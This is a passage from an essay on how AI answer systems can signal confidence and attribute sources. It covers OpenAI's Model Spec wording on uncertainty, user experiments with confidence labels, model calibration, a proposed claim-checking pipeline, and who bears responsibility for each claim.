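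OpenAI also suggests wording for uncertain answers. A model with no leading guess should say it doesn't know, and a model with a decent guess can write "I think" or "it might be". If the doubt is about the source, it can write "if my sources are correct". Models should avoid percentages unless asked, and put a qualifier near the part of the answer that needs it.

Some of the example replies come close to marking a claim's status. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the approved answer begins "There are reports suggesting" and gives the reported reason. It then adds the model's own guess at a reason the company "might also" have, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations, one because it states the reason as plain fact and the other because it calls everything speculation and gives no reason. Another example concerns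 an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and an acceptable reply recommends a proper tool and says that the model recalls the answer. This tells the user that the claim comes from memory, which "usually reversible" did not do.

These rules are mostly about how sure the model is, and "if my sources are correct" doesn't distinguish a claim backed by three independent trials from one made by a single blogger. Developers can also switch the rules off easily. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the Spec as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The advice on uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest of five levels. The rule against lying is one level higher, and a developer can override it with an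 explicit instruction. A company that builds a search product on the model could therefore tell it to leave out the qualifiers.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to answers that begin with "yes".

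Both companies' rules concern how a model should talk, and following them doesn't commit either company to the truth of a confident answer. Under the October 2025 text, when a user presses a model to take sides in a debate, the model should remind the user that its reply doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. That disclaimer is reasonable in a debate about taxes, but if a company made it about a drug's side effects, nobody would stand behind the answer.

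### How readers respond to marks of confidence

Marks are of little use if readers ignore them, and readers in a large recent experiment largely did. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no mark. The others had a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as one claiming that plant experts agree.

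Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Whether the answer was actually right made about as little difference. In the same group, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high. So people couldn't tell good answers from bad ones by reading them, and the marks did little to help.

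The experiment was a hard test for marks, though. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so they measured whether people react to a mark, not whether an honest mark helps them. Participants saw a single screenshot, had nothing at stake and couldn't open a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. A patient might rate an answer only slightly lower, 3.6 instead of 3.8, and still ring the pharmacist because of the words "low confidence".

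The team's interviews suggest that the effects were also small because people don't agree on what "confidence" means. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, variously took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Given an 85% label, one reader would thus expect about one answer in seven to be wrong, while another would see no need to check.

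Wording in the sentence itself may work better than a label under it. In 2024 the computer scientist Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction, which could have been chance. This counts somewhat against "this search found no study" in the rewritten answer, where "I found no study" might have influenced readers more. But "I" also encourages readers to think of the model as the one vouching for the answer.

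Hedging doesn't always help people decide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedges lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. One would expect this if the hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others, since people would then reject good answers along with bad ones.

Telling readers where a claim came from seems more promising than telling them how sure the system is. In Mahr and Csibra's hearsay experiments, "Somebody told me that" lowered belief more than ten times as much as the low-confidence marks did here. The two designs are too different for an exact comparison, and Mahr and Csibra's participants were judging people. But a vague source in the sentence is hard to misread, whereas "85%" evidently isn't. Research on AI answers points in the same direction. *Hallucinations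 in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. However, several studies found that people also trust links that don't support the claim.

### Whether the model knows how sure it is, and where a claim came from

To mark its claims honestly, a system must be able to determine which mark applies. For marks of confidence, this requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims a model gives a probability of 80% should be true. A model that gives 90% to a hundred claims, of which 70 turn out true, is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration is different from accuracy, because a model that is right 95% of the time but expresses certainty about everything gives readers no help in finding the other 5%.

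*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. When the researchers prompted them to state how confident they were, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, so that figure no longer describes them, but better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. A simple way for a company to test its system's calibration is to collect the claims the system called "probable" and count how many were true.

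Van Dort and Heuss's work on citations suggests that a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about where a claim came from. In a 2024 experiment, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou asked six leading models over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and supplied pages in which they had altered the answer. Models replaced their own correct answer with the wrong one on the page over 60% of the time, though less often when the altered answer was far from the correct one. A model that does this is not distinguishing "the page claims this" from "this is true", which it must do to separate what it relays from what it vouches for.

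To label a claim "one source judged reliable", a model must also be able to judge sources. When Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions in 2024, the models mostly favoured the page that best matched the query and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Newer chatbots seem to do better, judging by how often they debunked foreign propaganda in NPR's test, but those stories were known falsehoods that fact-checkers had already written about. Choosing between a drug's leaflet and a recent trial is harder because both are reputable sources.

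For these reasons a company shouldn't let the model assign the statuses by itself as it writes. "According to Wikipedia" is just another phrase that a language model can produce, whether or not Wikipedia contains the claim. Separate programs could assign the statuses after the model has written a draft:

1. Keep a record of every passage that went into the model's input.
2. Split the draft into single claims.
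3. Compare each claim with the recorded passages, and treat partial support as a failure until someone or something has narrowed the claim.
4. Trace the supporting pages back to their evidence, so that ten articles about one trial count as one source.
5. Give the claim a status and the wording that goes with it, or delete it if no status fits.

Comparing claims with their source passages would have caught "affects about 3% of users" and "usually reversible". The program that does the comparing also makes mistakes, as the over-strict classifier did in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues. When pages don't name their evidence, the system often can't trace it, and should then count the pages as one source. Direct quotation is the safest way for a machine to relay a source because a program can check the words letter by letter against the page, though this check can't show whether the source was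 joking.

### Too many hedges, and hedges that protect the company

When a system marks everything, readers can't tell which marks matter. Suppose it makes 100 claims, of which five are false. If it hedges 60 claims, including all five false ones, a hedged claim has about an 8% chance of being false, and readers will soon learn to skip the hedges. If it hedges only ten and catches four of the five, the chance rises to 40%. This leaves one false claim unmarked but gives readers a reason to pay attention to the hedges.

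Users also find constant caveats tiresome. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to one of its models that would cut back on unnecessary caveats and on "overly declarative phrasing". Those aims can conflict, and keeping the caveats that would change the user's behaviour is a reasonable way to choose between them. The rewritten hair-loss answer could drop "probably" with little harm, but it should keep "this search found no study of recovery", because a patient might be counting on recovery.

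Companies also have a selfish reason to hedge. If attribution lowers a speaker's commitment, a company's lawyers may want the system to attribute every claim and recommend a doctor after every answer. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

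A patient can object that if the system writes "according to the trial report" only so that the company can blame the researchers later, she gets the same claim as before with fewer people answerable for it. Marking a claim as relayed doesn't have to reduce the company's responsibility this way, because a company that names a source is still answerable for choosing it and reporting it fairly. Auditors could also measure what share of its claims a company vouches for. If it relays 95% of the claims in its medical answers without vouching for them, it is offering something much closer to a list of links and shouldn't advertise it as an answer.

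A company that clearly marks what it vouches for is easier to sue over those claims than a rival that stays vague and can later deny having vouched for anything. As long as vagueness carries less legal risk, companies are unlikely to mark their claims honestly without pressure from courts, regulators or customers.

### Marks in the sentence and marks on the screen

A company can state a claim's status in the answer's text, as the rewritten version does, or show it through colours, icons, labels and panels that open on a click.

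Words stay with the claim they mark. If the patient copies the sentence about Dr Novak into a message to her sister, the sister can see whose claim it is. An icon disappears when someone copies the text, and a voice assistant can't read out a colour. Readers also don't need to learn what "Dr Novak writes" means, whereas most iPhone users didn't know the icon that Apple had put on its summaries. The drawback is that the answer gets longer with every claim marked this way.

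Marks on the screen take up less room and can be very precise, but precise marks have had odd effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on how finely a system should show its uncertainty. When the system marked individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more but didn't get better at spotting its errors. When it marked the relations an answer claimed between things, people clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI and its marks. Perhaps they took the marks as a sign that the checking was already done, like the interviewee who thought high confidence meant "verified". Marks for whole answers and for relations made people less sure of their own final answers, but marks on tokens didn't.

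Showing users the evidence for an answer is better than showing them a verdict on its reliability. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred panels that drop down inside the conversation to ones that pop up over it. They liked extracts from the source because these showed exactly which part of the answer came from it. Some had followed links from chatbots to websites that didn't exist. One suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold, with a request to fact-check them. In a companion survey, 1,000 American AI users reported reviewing sources much more often than asking a chatbot how confident it was.

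This suggests that the sentence itself should state whatever would change what the reader does, such as the name of the person making a claim or the lack of any study. The rest can appear when the reader taps part of the answer. Tapping the trial figures could open the row of results they came from, and tapping "probably yes" could show that the system inferred it from the trial and the leaflet. Most people will never tap either, so the answer must not depend on those details.

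### Can a reader tell who stands behind each claim?

A company can test its marks by showing an answer to ordinary users, without letting them open the links, and asking who would be responsible for each claim if it turned out to be false. Users can name the company, name a source, or say they can't tell. The company then compares their replies with its record of where each claim came from. The answer passes if most users name the right party for every claim.

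The original hair-loss answer would probably fail. With a link to the trial at the end, many readers would name the researchers for both "affects about 3% of users" and "usually reversible", although the researchers had claimed neither. For the rewritten answer, the correct replies would be:

| Claim | Who stands behind it | What shows this |
|---|---|---|
| The drug probably causes hair loss | The company | The answer names nobody else |
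| 3% lost hair on the drug and 1% on placebo | The researchers for the figures, the company for choosing and reporting them | "In a trial" |
| Hair loss is rare | The drug's manufacturer | "The drug's leaflet lists" |
| Hair grew back in most of Dr Novak's patients | Dr Novak | "Dr Novak writes", and the quotation marks |
| The search found no study of recovery | The company | It describes the company's own search |
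| Patients should ask before stopping | The company | The answer names nobody else |

Readers can find the manufacturer and Dr Novak named in the text, but they can identify the AI company as the source of a claim only by elimination. This works only if the company accepts responsibility for the claims it doesn't attribute, for example by publishing a promise to treat them as its own and correct them when they are wrong. Google has argued in court that ordinary users wouldn't take its overviews to convey facts. Even if a patient correctly read "probably yes" as Google's own claim, Google could still deny having told her anything.
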